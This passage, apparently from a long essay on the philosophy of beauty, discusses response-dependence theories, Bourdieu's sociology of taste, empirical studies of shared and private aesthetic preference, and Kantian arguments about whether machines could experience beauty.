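| Any competent judge, if only today's ten dissenters qualify | 0 of 10 | Not beautiful |

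If *J* is people alive today, the verdict stays the same over time. The 90 future listeners who dislike the music are then wrong to deny that it is beautiful, provided they use the word as people do today. But they could equally take *J* to be themselves. "It is beautiful" would then be true when said today, "It is not beautiful" would be true when said later, and today's listeners and future listeners would not be disagreeing. The theory gives no reason to prefer today's listeners, except that they are using the word now.

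A theorist might try to avoid favouring one century by fixing *J* to the constitution that human beings actually have, as in the theory that Zangwill discusses without fully endorsing, but would still have to say which upbringing counts. If people in both centuries have the same biology, the same constitution is compatible with 90 per cent approval after one upbringing and 10 per cent after another.

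If *J* shifts with the population, the music stops being beautiful even though none of its notes have changed. Some people will accept that, as they accept that a joke can stop being funny. A less welcome consequence is that anyone could make a dull tune beautiful just by changing the listeners.

Admitting any competent judge sounds fairer, but applying that rule requires knowing who is competent, and the example specifies only who enjoys the music. Today's ten dissenters might be the only trained listeners, or the only ones with a grudge against the composer. Deciding by majority also produces absurd results. If all 200 people are competent, exactly half of the judges enjoy the music, and adding one competent machine that does not enjoy it would put those who do in the minority, at 100 of 201. Since software can be copied, whoever made the copies could decide what is beautiful. A theorist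 who admits machines as judges would do better to ask what each kind of judge tends to feel than to count votes.

The zero for the machines is ambiguous too. They might enjoy other music but dislike this piece, which would make them dissenting judges, or they might be unable to enjoy anything, in which case their lack of enjoyment is no evidence against the music.

All these verdicts are compatible with the same facts about who enjoys the music, so more surveys would not show which choice of *J* is correct. A fittingness theorist would ask whether the music merits enjoyment rather than count who enjoys it, and would then have to explain what merit is.

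### Objections

Pablo Picasso's *Guernica* shocks and distresses people, and it would probably be a worse painting if it were pleasant. Many defenders of pleasure therefore widen *R* to include any experience that people value for its own sake, even a painful one. Van der Berg reports the philosopher James Shelley's reply that pleasure can explain why an experience is worth having, because the value of pleasure needs no explanation, but despair cannot. If viewers value the despair they feel in front of *Guernica*, there must be some further reason, which may well be something good about the painting. The objection is a bigger problem for the claim that all aesthetic value comes from pleasure than for a theory limited to beauty, since "beautiful" may be the wrong word for *Guernica*, as it is for *Beloved*.

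Shelley has pressed a related objection, partly in his work with Watkins. If a great painting is valuable only because of the experience of standing in front of it, a headset that reproduced that experience exactly would seem just as good. Most defenders of the pleasure account answer that the valuable experience is an experience *of that painting*, so the headset cannot supply it. Shelley thinks that to explain why this matters, they will have to appeal to the painting's own value, which is what the experience was supposed to explain.

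A defender can avoid the circularity by saying that the experience is valuable simply because it is pleasant, but then an equally pleasant headset would be just as valuable. Some philosophers would partly accept this consequence. Van der Berg cites Robert Stecker, who accepts that aesthetic value is only a means to good experiences. Despite the objection, someone can still hold the more modest view that pleasing suitable judges is what makes things beautiful, without claiming that this explains why beauty is valuable.

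King's own objection concerns works that change how people think. A novel can be insightful about marriage, Barbara Hepworth's sculptures can help people see the spaces between objects, and John Cage's music can help them hear the spaces between sounds. These effects seem to make the works better, but they don't fit the formula. It relies on responses that are about the object, such as amusement at a joke or awe at a storm, whereas the insight people get from the novel is about marriage.

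If a dispositional theorist drops the requirement that responses be about the object, the theory can't separate responses from mere side effects. A pill that makes people see red is not itself red. The fittingness theorist has a different problem, which is how to separate the right kind of reason for a response from the wrong kind. If a tyrant will hurt people who do not admire him, they have a reason to admire him, but it is the wrong kind and does not make him admirable. Gaining a new way of seeing seems to be a perfectly good reason to appreciate a sculpture, even though this reason, like the one the tyrant creates, is a benefit to the person who responds.

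A response-dependence theorist could deny that insight makes a work valuable in itself, or could call it an artistic value and not an aesthetic one. King thinks the first reply denies something obvious. The second tends towards formalism, the doctrine that only features such as shape, colour and pitch matter aesthetically, which almost nobody now holds. King prefers to keep response-dependence for some aesthetic properties, perhaps including beauty, and to explain the others differently. This restriction matters little to someone asking what makes red cliffs beautiful, but it matters more to anyone who hoped response-dependence would explain everything good about *Beloved*.

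Ideal critics may also disagree with one another, as Hume expected. A reader may love Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, without being mistaken at any age. Hume thought such differences would affect only how highly critics praised a work. Evers calls this view too optimistic, because critics disagree about whether the film *Boyhood* is a failure and whether the artist Damien Hirst is a charlatan. On the view that a work is good only when all ideal critics would respond well to it, anyone who calls *Boyhood* good is wrong if even one ideal critic would be unmoved by it.

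Some of these critics may not be ideal, but Evers suspects that they would keep their verdicts even if it turned out that no one had missed a detail or misunderstood the film's genre. This suggests that they were never trying to report what all ideal critics would feel. Alan Goldman relativises aesthetic properties to groups of critics with similar sensibilities, but then the two camps no longer contradict each other. It seems better to admit that there is no right answer about some works. Hume needed his standard to place Milton above Ogilby, and it would still do so.

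Evers also argues that people treat other people's responses as the wrong sort of evidence. If friends admire a novel you thought was bad, you might reread it to look for something you missed. If you find nothing new, you can reasonably keep your opinion. On the dispositional theory, their admiration should count directly as evidence, at least if they are good judges. This is a difficulty for the theory, though perhaps a smaller one than Evers suggests, since people often choose films based on reviews. Evers grants that non-experts defer more about artistic merit than about beauty.

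A last objection is that nobody can identify the ideal critics without already knowing which works are good. Hume replied that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, even if people argue about it. He also trusted the test of time, since Homer had pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London. Hume thought general rules of art could confirm a critic's judgment, as the key at the bottom of the barrel confirmed the wine tasters'. But he derived those rules from what has pleased people in many countries and ages, so this check also depends on human feelings.

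### Beauty as a power

In *Aesthetic Properties as Powers*, Simoniti (2017) tries to avoid the problem of choosing critics. He imagines the painter Robert Delaunay walking into the church of Saint-Séverin and feeling exhilarated by the playful light and shadow. Delaunay returns several times to paint it, and his exhilaration fades as he works, but he has to keep seeing the playfulness because that is what he is trying to paint. By contrast, a person who looks at a red wall normally keeps experiencing red.

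One could object that Delaunay no longer sees the playfulness and only infers that the church would exhilarate someone in a fresher mood. Simoniti answers that Delaunay seems better placed to see the playfulness than he was on the first day. Similarly, a jaded Leonardo scholar may see more in the *Mona Lisa* than an enraptured tourist does.

Simoniti concludes that people perceive an object's power to cause an experience, and can do so without having the experience. He defines an aesthetic property as an object's power to cause experience *E* in observer *O*. Lead's power to poison people is similar, in that it belongs to the lead even though its effects occur in people. Many philosophers would reduce such a power to the object's other features together with the laws of nature, but Simoniti treats it as a basic property that itself causes things. He calls his view realism, but beauty as he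 defines it is not mind-independent in Hanson's sense, because if the light in Saint-Séverin could never exhilarate anyone, the church would lack the power to exhilarate.

A critic who calls something beautiful is therefore claiming that it has power over some audience, and she doesn't need special credentials to do so. She may mean that a mountain range can move almost any human being, or that a modernist painting can move people who know modernist painting. Others can ask which audience she means and how strong the power is, then check her answer against evidence from psychology or art history.

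On this definition, the piece of music can have great power to please today's listeners, little power to please future ones and none to please the machines, without contradiction. But we cannot say whether it is beautiful until somebody names an audience, and almost anything can please some audience. Simoniti leaves the choice of *J* to critics and the context in which they speak, so the definition does not settle it. A flattering artwork also has a power to please, and the definition does not show why that power should count for less.

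### Must the judges be human?

All of these theories can be stated without the word "human". Simoniti's definition mentions only an observer. Hume's five marks are abilities and habits. He wrote that there is a sound and a defective state "in each creature", although in the next sentence he looked for agreement "among men".

Someone might restrict *J* to humans on the grounds that "beautiful" means pleasing to suitable human judges. That definition would still allow for a parallel property of pleasing suitable judges of another kind, and it would not show that this property isn't also a kind of aesthetic value. Similarly, "edible" usually means edible for humans, and the fact that goats eat thistles is no objection to that usage, but there are also facts about what is edible for goats.

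A better argument appeals to human nature. Hume expected critics to agree because he thought human minds share an "internal fabric" that certain forms naturally please. A being with a very different mind might satisfy all five marks and still enjoy different things. But Hume also said that when people disagree because their "internal frame" differs, and neither side is to blame, no standard can settle the disagreement. Extended to other beings, this supports separate standards for different kinds of judge rather than a single human standard for all of them.

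Evers describes a case of Zangwill's in which tomatoes look to Martians the way grass looks to us. Zangwill thinks we would not call the Martians' colour judgements mistaken, yet he calls people who fail to appreciate the Alhambra defective and not merely different. We would need a reason for measuring a Martian by human responses before calling it defective for being unmoved by the Alhambra. If we call it merely different, we admit that it may have a standard of its own.

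If the response *R* is pleasure, a machine that feels nothing is not a suitable judge. Neither is a human who has never felt pleasure, so the requirement concerns feeling rather than species. A judge may also need knowledge of human life, since a critic who knows nothing about grief will misjudge an elegy. But Hume required critics to put themselves in the position of audiences from other nations and ages, and he treated this as something they could learn. This requirement doesn't apply to cliffs and sunsets, which don't address an audience.

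Hume's essay also shows how easily a restriction can slip in. His stated test was experience in comparing many works, which a person of any class or nation can acquire. Yet his example sorted people by class and nation: he wrote that even the coarsest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with the highest admiration. To justify restricting *J* to human beings, one would have to show either that no other being could have the abilities and feelings the theory requires, or that being human matters in itself.

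## How far taste is made by society

Hume thought that practice and comparison improve a critic's taste, but he did not ask who gets the practice or who chooses the works to compare. In *Distinction* (1984), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu asked both questions about France. He argued that people learn at home and at school how to appreciate art, and then mistake what they have learned for a natural gift. Their tastes mark them as members of a class and help make class differences look deserved.

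### What Bourdieu found

Bourdieu relied mainly on a questionnaire that 1,217 people answered in 1963 and 1967–68. The interviewer read out the titles of sixteen pieces of music and asked who had composed each. Among people with only a primary-school or trade certificate, 67 per cent could name no more than two of the composers, compared with 7 per cent of people with a university degree or higher. No manual or clerical worker named twelve or more, but 78 per cent of teachers in higher education did.

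That was a test of knowledge, and a chemistry quiz might have given similar results. The answers about what people said they liked are more interesting. Each person chose three favourites from a list of sixteen works, including Johann Strauss's waltz *The Blue Danube* and Bach's *The Well-Tempered Clavier*, a collection of preludes and fugues for keyboard.

| Class and highest qualification | People | Chose *The Blue Danube* | Chose *The Well-Tempered Clavier* |
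|---|---|---|---|
| Working class, none or primary/trade certificate | 143 | 65% | 1% |
| Middle class, none or primary/trade certificate | 243 | 64% | 1.5% |
| Middle class, lower-secondary certificate or above | 335 | 27% | 8% |
| Upper class, none or primary/trade certificate | 25 | 17% | 8% |
| Upper class, most selective qualifications | 71 | 11.5% | 29.5% |

Within the middle class, people with more schooling were less than half as likely to choose the waltz. Class also made a difference among people with little schooling, although the upper-class group in that comparison was very small. Money does not explain the whole pattern, because the waltz was a favourite of 21.5 per cent of industrial and commercial employers but only 10 per cent of primary-school teachers.

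In Bourdieu's survey, taste followed education most closely and the father's occupation second. The link with education was just as strong in areas that schools did not teach, such as jazz and cinema. Bourdieu inferred that schooling passes on a general attitude as well as facts. He called this attitude the aesthetic disposition, the habit of attending to how a thing is made and presented rather than what it is for. Working-class respondents more often expected a picture to serve a purpose, and judged it partly by whether its subject was decent or agreeable.

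Bourdieu thought the aesthetic disposition comes most easily to people who do not have to worry about necessities. He directed this argument at Kant. If disinterested pleasure is a habit of comfortable people, Kant described the taste of one class and presented it as the taste of humanity. Bourdieu also wrote that "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier," meaning that people judge one another by their tastes.

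A follower of Hume could accept every number in the table, since schooling may help people hear what is in a fugue, much as it helps them follow a proof. Bourdieu's better evidence against this reading comes from works that become popular. He counted a liking for *La Traviata* as popular taste because wide circulation had lowered the opera's standing, though the music had not changed. If educated listeners responded only to the music, its popularity should not have put them off. However, they may have grown bored from hearing it too often, rather than rejected it out of snobbery.

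Brisson (2021), in *La distinction culturelle chez les adolescents*, argues that Bourdieu described tendencies, and that he found the taste for prestigious works mainly in the most educated parts of the upper class. Brisson is replying to the many later sociologists who read Bourdieu as claiming that the upper classes despise popular culture, and who rejected that claim. Brisson also found that taste already varies with social position in early adolescence. Openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity about new experiences, predicted the aesthetic disposition better than social background did. But openness also varied strongly with social background, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

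The works that carry prestige also differ between countries. Li argues that foreign music has become a source of status in China's most developed megacities, based on a survey of 1,048 people there and interviews with 21.

### Three claims about society and beauty

"Society makes taste" can mean that society shapes who likes what, as Bourdieu's survey suggests. It can also mean that society, through museums, schools and critics, settles which things people treat as beautiful. In the strong form of social construction, it means that beauty is only a status society gives to things, like being legal tender.

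None of these claims implies the next. Upbringing could determine who enjoys *The Well-Tempered Clavier* even if what makes the work beautiful is that it would please suitable judges. Institutions can also determine what people believe without making those beliefs true, as when geology textbooks taught students that the continents do not move.

The history of Impressionism is difficult to reconcile with the view that beauty is only a status that society confers. The psychologist James Cutting (2003) recounts that in 1876 the painter Gustave Caillebotte began buying pictures by friends such as Monet and Renoir, though many people thought much of this work was unsellable. When he died in 1894, he left his collection to the French state. Jean-Léon Gérôme, an influential painter of the official school, reportedly called it filth, and the state eventually took only 38 of the works.

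Caillebotte owned Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette*, which now hangs in the Musée d'Orsay. If beauty is a status that institutions confer, the painting was not beautiful when he bought it and became beautiful later, without any change to the canvas. Anyone who called it beautiful in the 1870s would have been wrong, just as it would be wrong to call a banknote legal tender before the law made it so.

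A defender could say that Caillebotte was proposing a status for the pictures rather than reporting one they already had. But his admirers usually say that he saw something Gérôme missed, and on the defender's account there was nothing to see. The defender might instead say that the Impressionists were a small society that had already given the pictures this status. But that would allow any group of friends to make a picture beautiful, and Gérôme's friends to make the same picture ugly.

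### The argument from disagreement

People often conclude from differences in taste that beauty is subjective. Shelley wrote *Is Beauty Subjective?* as a reply for undergraduates who arrive at his classes already convinced of this.

He begins by noting that people also agree about beauty. Few dispute that the Taj Mahal or Mount Fuji is beautiful. If disagreement is evidence for subjectivism, agreement should be evidence against it, and a good theory has to explain why we find both.

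Disagreement by itself is also weak evidence that taste is subjective. Astronomers disagree about whether a large ninth planet orbits at the edge of the solar system, but nobody concludes that its existence is subjective. A subjectivist will answer that astronomers know how to settle the matter and people who argue about art do not. Shelley replies that he has lost too many arguments about art to believe they can't be settled. He imagines Joan, who finds the slow movement of a late Beethoven quartet boring, and Maya, who tells her to notice how it hints at a melody for long stretches before breaking into one. Joan listens again, two or three times, and may begin to hear what Maya hears.

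This example is not decisive, because repeated listening can increase liking by itself. Joan might come to like the music even if Maya had pointed out nothing worth hearing. Testing this would require comparing how repetition affects people's liking for good music and for bad. Researchers have tried this comparison with paintings.

Shelley also argues that if "beautiful" only meant "beautiful to me", Joan and Maya could both be right, and they would not be disagreeing. Since they clearly are, he concludes that beauty must be objective in some sense, though probably a moderate one that allows it to be subjective in another.

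This objection works against the view that each beholder's opinion settles the matter for that beholder. It works less well against the social view, because Joan and Maya could disagree about a status that their society confers, and one of them could be wrong. The difficulty returns when the speakers belong to different societies. They would then be talking about different things and not disagreeing, like the present and future listeners to the same piece of music.

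### How much people agree, and about what

The mixture that Shelley wants explained depends on what people are looking at. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, measured preferences for photographs of faces, landscapes, building exteriors, interiors and works of art. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), people rated how pleasing they found the images, and in another task they pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen. People agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and very little about architecture or art. Different groups had judged the different kinds of image, so the researchers then had the same people judge both landscapes and buildings. These people also agreed more about the landscapes, although each person's own choices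 were just as consistent for the buildings.

Vessel and colleagues suggest that people value similar features in faces and landscapes because these matter to most people's behaviour in similar ways. A building's style matters to different people for different reasons, or not at all, so they draw on their own experience to judge it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments measured agreement and did not test what causes it. Weinberger, Christensen and colleagues (2021) also found that people's responses varied less for natural landscapes than for built settings.

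Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) measured how much of taste is shared in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. They asked 95 women, mostly psychology undergraduates in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces, and to rate them all again a week later. Half of the women rated the images by their own taste, while the others estimated how much people in general would like them.

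The calculation divides up the variation in the ratings. If everyone gives one face a high score and another a low score, the variation comes from the faces, and this is shared taste. If Anna prefers the first face and Lena prefers the second, and both do so again a week later, the variation comes from the particular pairing of person and face. This is private taste. The second session separates it from mere inconsistency. The private share is then

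private share = person-by-image variance ÷ (person-by-image variance + image variance).

Among the women who used their own taste, roughly three quarters of taste in abstract art was private, compared with two fifths of taste in faces. The formula gave 1.342 ÷ (1.342 + 0.460), or about 0.74, for the paintings and 0.677 ÷ (0.677 + 1.179), or about 0.36, for the faces. A second version, which also counts some people's habit of giving higher scores overall as part of their taste, gave 0.79 and 0.44. An earlier study of faces by Johannes Hönekopp, who introduced the method, found an even split between private and shared taste.

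These numbers limit how much of taste class can explain. The women were close in age and most were studying the same subject at the same university, yet they mostly disagreed about the paintings. Bourdieu's survey compared groups, and a group can lean towards Bach even if its members' tastes differ a great deal. Reputation can't explain much of the women's agreement either, because an earlier check had shown that the paintings were almost unknown to ordinary viewers.

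The shares depend on the images. If all the faces were about equally attractive, raters would have few differences to agree on, and private taste would seem to account for a larger share. The researchers chose varied sets for this reason.

### Where private taste comes from

Private taste might come from a person's genes instead of from experience. Researchers can estimate this by comparing twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genetic variants, and fraternal twins share half on average. If identical twins resemble each other in taste more than fraternal twins do, genes probably contribute.

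Germine, Russell and colleagues (2015) studied people's taste in faces in *Individual aesthetic preferences for faces are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*. They first tested more than 35,000 volunteers online, according to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015), and then studied twins. Medical News Today reports that two people picked at random agreed on average 48 per cent of the time, even after the researchers allowed for people's inconsistency with themselves. Genes accounted for only about 22 per cent of the variation in individual preferences.

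This supports the social view less than it seems to, because Germine said the experiences that matter are subtler and more individual than those that members of a family share. Twins who grow up together have the same parents and social class, and usually the same neighbourhood. If these had a large effect on taste in faces, the twins in each pair, whether identical or fraternal, should have similar tastes for that reason, and the study would have counted the similarity as a family influence. So experience shapes people's taste in faces, but class seems to have little effect on it.

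Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared across visual domains*, studied the same Australian twins, who had also rated scenes and abstract images. Averaged over the three kinds of image, the ratings of identical twins correlated at 0.64, those of fraternal twins at 0.60 and those of unrelated people at 0.54. Most of the agreement between twins was therefore also present between unrelated people.

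The researchers also measured how typical each person's taste was, meaning how closely their ratings matched everyone else's. Genes helped to explain typicality for faces and scenes. For abstract images, the researchers found no genetic influence, only effects of the experiences that twins share, such as their upbringing, and of those they don't. Abstract images are the closest of the three to the art in Bourdieu's survey, so the effect of a shared upbringing there fits his theory, although having typical taste is not the same as liking the pictures one's parents liked.

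Estimates like these apply only to the population studied. If everyone grew up in identical surroundings, genes would explain nearly all the remaining differences in taste, even though their effects would be no stronger.

### Music without harmony

Shared taste could come from shared biology or shared culture. Students in Vienna all have human eyes, but they have also seen many of the same advertisements and films and gone on similar school trips. To separate the two influences, researchers need to study people who grew up in a different culture.

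Western listeners find some combinations of notes pleasant, or consonant, and others unpleasant, or dissonant. The frequencies in consonant ones tend to form simple ratios, such as 3 to 2, and many scientists have supposed that people innately prefer them. McDermott, Schultz and colleagues (2016), in *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception*, tested this with the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon whose own music has no harmony. They played chords to 64 Tsimane' in a village that outsiders could reach only by canoe, and to comparison groups in a Bolivian town, the Bolivian capital and the United States. Everyone rated the chords on a four-point scale from dislike to like.

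Americans, especially musicians, strongly preferred the consonant chords. Bolivians in the city and the town had a weaker preference. The Tsimane' liked consonant and dissonant chords equally.

Several checks rule out simpler explanations for the Tsimane' indifference to dissonance. The Tsimane' preferred laughter to gasps, so they understood the task. In a second study they could usually tell when the components of a tone were out of tune with one another, and even those who heard this best did not mind it. The researchers also built harmonies from recordings of Tsimane' songs, in case the earlier chords had been too foreign. American listeners, who did not know the songs, preferred the consonant versions, but Tsimane' listeners still did not.

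Every group did share one preference, for smooth tones over rough ones. Two tones that are close in frequency produce a rapid beating, which listeners hear as roughness.

*The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* notes that other researchers have challenged how far the 2016 result generalises, and argues that cultural differences do not exclude a shared biological basis. The 2016 result has held up in further tests of Tsimane' villagers. The most recent is reported in *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians*, by McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues (2025). Roads, phones and electricity have begun to reach some villages, so the researchers asked 107 villagers sixteen questions about topics such as schooling, trade, television and Christian hymns, and used the answers to divide them into a more connected half and a less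 connected half.

The more connected half of the Tsimane' villagers slightly preferred consonance, and the less connected half showed no such preference. This contrast is weaker evidence of cultural influence than it may appear, because a significant result in one group and none in the other does not establish that the groups differ. A direct comparison found no significant difference between them for intervals and chords, though it did find one for single tones whose components were in or out of tune. Tsimane' who had moved to a nearby town had a clearer preference for consonance, and people in Boston had a much stronger one. Together, these results make cultural exposure a likely cause, but the researchers could not assign people to grow up with a radio, so some other difference between the groups might still contribute.

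McPherson-McNato and colleagues warn that as more people hear the same music, studies in different countries will find more agreement in taste, and researchers may mistake that agreement for part of human nature.

### Does familiarity make the canon?

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, even when they do not remember the exposure. They call this the mere exposure effect. If it is strong enough, famous paintings might stay in the canon, the set of works that a culture holds in high esteem, largely because people keep seeing them.

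Cutting tested this with Caillebotte's collection. He paired 66 of its pictures with 66 others, each by the same artist, from about the same years and with a similar subject. He and an assistant then searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 images in 980 books. When adults compared the two pictures in a pair, they tended to prefer the one that appeared more often in the books, whether or not they recognised it. Children's preferences were not linked to the number of reproductions.

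Cutting found Cézanne's *La Maison du pendu* 165 times and his *Cour de ferme à Auvers* 30 times. In the first study, 65 per cent of adults but only 28 per cent of the children preferred the more familiar picture.

Editors may reproduce the better picture more often, and adults may prefer it because it is better. The children's choices count against this explanation if the difference in quality is easy to see, but not if seeing it takes the practice that Hume asked of critics. Cutting assumed that the works in the canon deserve their place, and that many others deserve one just as much but were left out largely by historical accident.

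*Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) tested whether familiarity makes people like bad paintings more, as it should if taste depended on familiarity alone. It compared landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais with landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose paintings of glowing cottages sold in enormous numbers and whom critics despised. People liked Kinkade's paintings less after more exposure. They liked Millais's more, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, which quotes one of the researchers as concluding that quality matters as well as familiarity.

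This result fits Hume's warning that florid beauty soon palls. It also partly answers the worry about Joan and the Beethoven quartet, because repetition evidently does not make people like everything more. But the two painters differ in many ways besides quality. Kinkade's colours are more saturated, for example, and people may tire of a very sweet style whether or not the sweetness is a fault.

For a later experiment, the researchers considered using Armen Eloyan as an example of a bad painter because his work seemed crude enough. They dropped him when his pictures grew on them, reasoning that if he were bad by their criteria, they should have come to like him less. This is a sensible way to discover that one has misjudged a painter, but if researchers exclude bad painters whose work they come to like, their experiments can no longer show that exposure makes people like bad art less. The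 Kinkade experiment avoids this problem only because critics had already condemned Kinkade's work, and Bourdieu would ask how those critics' social position shaped their judgment.

Institutions can also influence taste through labels. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Everyone On Taste*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a museum visitor who is awestruck by a Renaissance-style sculpture until the placard says somebody in Ohio mass-produced it around 1995 for rich dentists. The visitor comes to despise it, and then the curator admits the placard was a prank and the sculptor was Michelangelo. Alexander would like at least some critics to judge blind, as medical researchers do in placebo-controlled drug trials.

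Many philosophers would reply that a work's history is part of what people appreciate, and they have a good case about artistic merit. It is much harder to defend letting that history change one's judgment of how beautiful the marble looks.

### From human agreement to other minds

The evidence supports the claim that society shapes who likes what, more strongly for music and art than for faces or landscapes. Even in art, individual differences within a social group can be very large. The claim that society fixes what counts as beautiful has some support, if it means that institutions influence which works people see and admire. Kinkade's critics and Caillebotte's purchases both show that institutions do not have complete control.

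These studies do not show that beauty is entirely made by society. People agreed to some extent about paintings with no reputation, and the Tsimane' disliked rough synthetic tones that no institution had ranked. Someone could still argue that being pleasant is not enough to make a tone beautiful, and that society has to supply the rest. Surveys of what people like cannot establish that view, so it needs a separate argument.

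It would be just as hasty to infer from widespread human agreement that any mind would find the same things beautiful. All the participants were human, and when every judge has the same kind of eyes, ears and needs, a study cannot show whether they agree because of the object or because of what they have in common.

Vessel attributes people's agreement about faces to the importance of faces in everyone's social life. If that is right, a being that has no use for faces has no reason to share the agreement. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics lists open views, water and signs of human use among the features that people like in landscapes. These are useful to an animal that drinks, walks and looks for company. A being without those needs might like such landscapes for some other reason, but human agreement doesn't give us grounds to expect that.

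Roughness is an even clearer case, because every group in the Tsimane' study disliked it. It is the beating that arises when two nearby frequencies interact in the inner ear. When McDermott and colleagues played one tone to each ear, the roughness largely disappeared, although the frequencies were unchanged. A listener that received each frequency separately would therefore have no roughness to dislike.

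Chickens and frogs sometimes share human preferences, but their eyes, ears and nervous systems are related to ours, so this doesn't show whether a very different mind would agree. Testing that would require such a mind, and it would have to have formed its tastes without learning them from people.

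## What a mind needs in order to find something beautiful

To test whether a very different mind shares human taste, we would first have to decide what counts as having taste. Philosophers who doubt that a machine could have taste often start from Kant, who thought that judgements of beauty must rest on a particular kind of feeling.

### Kant's account

If a woman picks up a spiral shell on a beach and calls it beautiful, then on Kant's account she does so because looking at it pleases her. Her pleasure is disinterested, which means that it does not come from a desire, and Kant thought that it does not produce one by itself either.

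The woman also judges the shell beautiful without a rule. She recognises it as a shell by applying a concept, and she could list the features that make something a shell. Kant denied that there is any such list for beauty, so on his view nobody can prove to her that the shell is beautiful by measuring its spiral.

*Beauty and Testimony* (Hopkins 2000) explains where Kant thought the pleasure came from. In ordinary perception, the imagination combines what the senses deliver, and the understanding finds a concept that fits it. When the woman admires the shell, the two capacities work in harmony without settling on a concept. The shell's form seems suited to being understood, although she can name no purpose that explains it. Kant called this harmony the free play of imagination and understanding, and he thought she was conscious of it only through her pleasure.

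Someone who finds a shell beautiful also demands that other people agree, which she would not do if she merely liked the taste of Canary wine. Kant wrote that she does not base this demand on how often people have agreed with her before. He thought she was entitled to make it because free play uses only the capacities that people need to know anything at all. A shell that prompts free play in her mind should therefore do so in anyone's.

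A well-known difficulty with this explanation is that if every object people can know engages these capacities, it is unclear why some objects are not beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theory of free play "not particularly plausible", but credits Kant with finding the right problem, which is how a judgement based on feeling can be correct or incorrect.

Hopkins points out that Kant's justification appeals only to the capacity for knowledge, not to accidents of human nature. A machine that could know things might therefore be among those whose agreement the woman can demand. But Kant also wrote in the *Critique* that beauty exists only for human beings, because they are both animal and rational. He thought that pleasant things exist for animals too and that goodness concerns every rational being, but that beauty would not exist for a pure spirit, which has reason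 but no body.

### The argument against machines

*Why Computers Could Never Experience Beauty* (revised August 2026), by the psychiatrist and philosopher Burton, gives a version of the Kantian case. Burton allows that a computer might recognise a beautiful face, predict people's preferences and compose music that moves them, but denies that any of this is experiencing beauty. Burton's reasoning can be put as an argument with three premises.

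1. To find something beautiful, one must feel pleasure in it.
2. Only a conscious being can feel pleasure.
3. AI systems are not conscious.
4. So AI systems find nothing beautiful.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion covers only existing systems. Burton's title makes a claim about all possible computers. Supporting that claim would require either the further premise that no computer could ever be conscious or a different kind of reason.

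One of Burton's two arguments is that human beings belong both to the world of cause and effect and to a world of reason and freedom, while computers belong only to the first. But Kant thought that scientists would find only causes and effects in human beings too, and that nobody can observe the freedom behind them. If the mechanism of a brain doesn't rule out freedom, it is hard to see why the mechanism of a computer would.

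Burton's other reason is that a computer is always directed towards an end and never wants to stop and admire the view. Dwivedi (2025), in *The Algorithmic Gaze*, similarly objects that image generators always work towards some goal, such as keeping users engaged or reducing errors in training. This confuses the goal of the process that shaped a system with what the system is doing now. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but the woman on the beach is not trying to have children. Dwivedi also lists a lack of desire among the reasons why AI cannot feel disinterested pleasure, which is odd, because disinterested pleasure is supposed to be free of desire.

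### Does finding something beautiful require pleasure?

Some people perceive music normally but get little or no pleasure from it, a condition called specific musical anhedonia. In *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia*, Mas-Herrero (2014) identified healthy people who rated music as giving them little pleasure and showed none of the involuntary bodily responses that pleasurable music usually causes. They responded normally to winning money. According to *Musical pleasure and reward*, such people can also tell which emotion a passage of music is meant to convey.

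Brain scans suggest that musical anhedonia, a lack of pleasure in music, involves a weak connection between hearing and reward. *Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia* compared three groups of 15 people who differed in how rewarding they found music. In the group with anhedonia, music produced less activity than usual in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, but a gambling task produced a normal amount. The link between that system and the right auditory cortex, which processes sound, was also weaker. UBneuro's *understanding why music is not rewarding for everyone*, a University of Barcelona account of a recent review, likewise describes the condition as poor communication between hearing and reward systems that both work.

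A man with this condition could write down a tune, say that it is mournful and know that critics admire it. If he said it did nothing for him, most people would conclude that he did not find it beautiful, at least in the sense that involves feeling. It is less clear whether he could still judge it beautiful. Normal scores for perceiving music and recognising its mood do not show that he could tell a beautiful tune from a dull one on his own.

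People with musical anhedonia sometimes still take pleasure in music. Romkey, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged*, played short rhythmic patterns to 17 people with the condition and 17 similar people without it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much pleasure they reported or how much they wanted to move. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and the researchers suggest that the urge to move may make up for some of the missing pleasure. Researchers commonly define the condition as scoring in the lowest tenth on a questionnaire, so the Barcelona estimate that about 10 per cent of people have it partly reflects that cutoff.

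Critics who judge well while unmoved are better evidence about judgement. A competition juror who hears the same sonata for the ninth time in a day may pick out the most beautiful performance without enjoying any of them. Similarly, Delaunay still saw the playfulness of the light in Saint-Séverin after his exhilaration had faded. If the first premise requires pleasure on every occasion, the juror is a counterexample. But she probably trained her ear on sonatas she loved, and people would trust her less if she had never enjoyed one.

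A weaker premise would require only that a judge has felt pleasure in beautiful things at some time. The man with musical anhedonia might satisfy it because he enjoys paintings, which would give him some idea of what other people get from music, but a machine that had never felt anything would not. A still weaker premise would require only that somebody has felt the pleasure. A language model would easily satisfy this one, because people's feelings shaped much of the text it learned from, but its judgments would then depend on other people's responses as much as a man's do when he repeats what his guidebook says.

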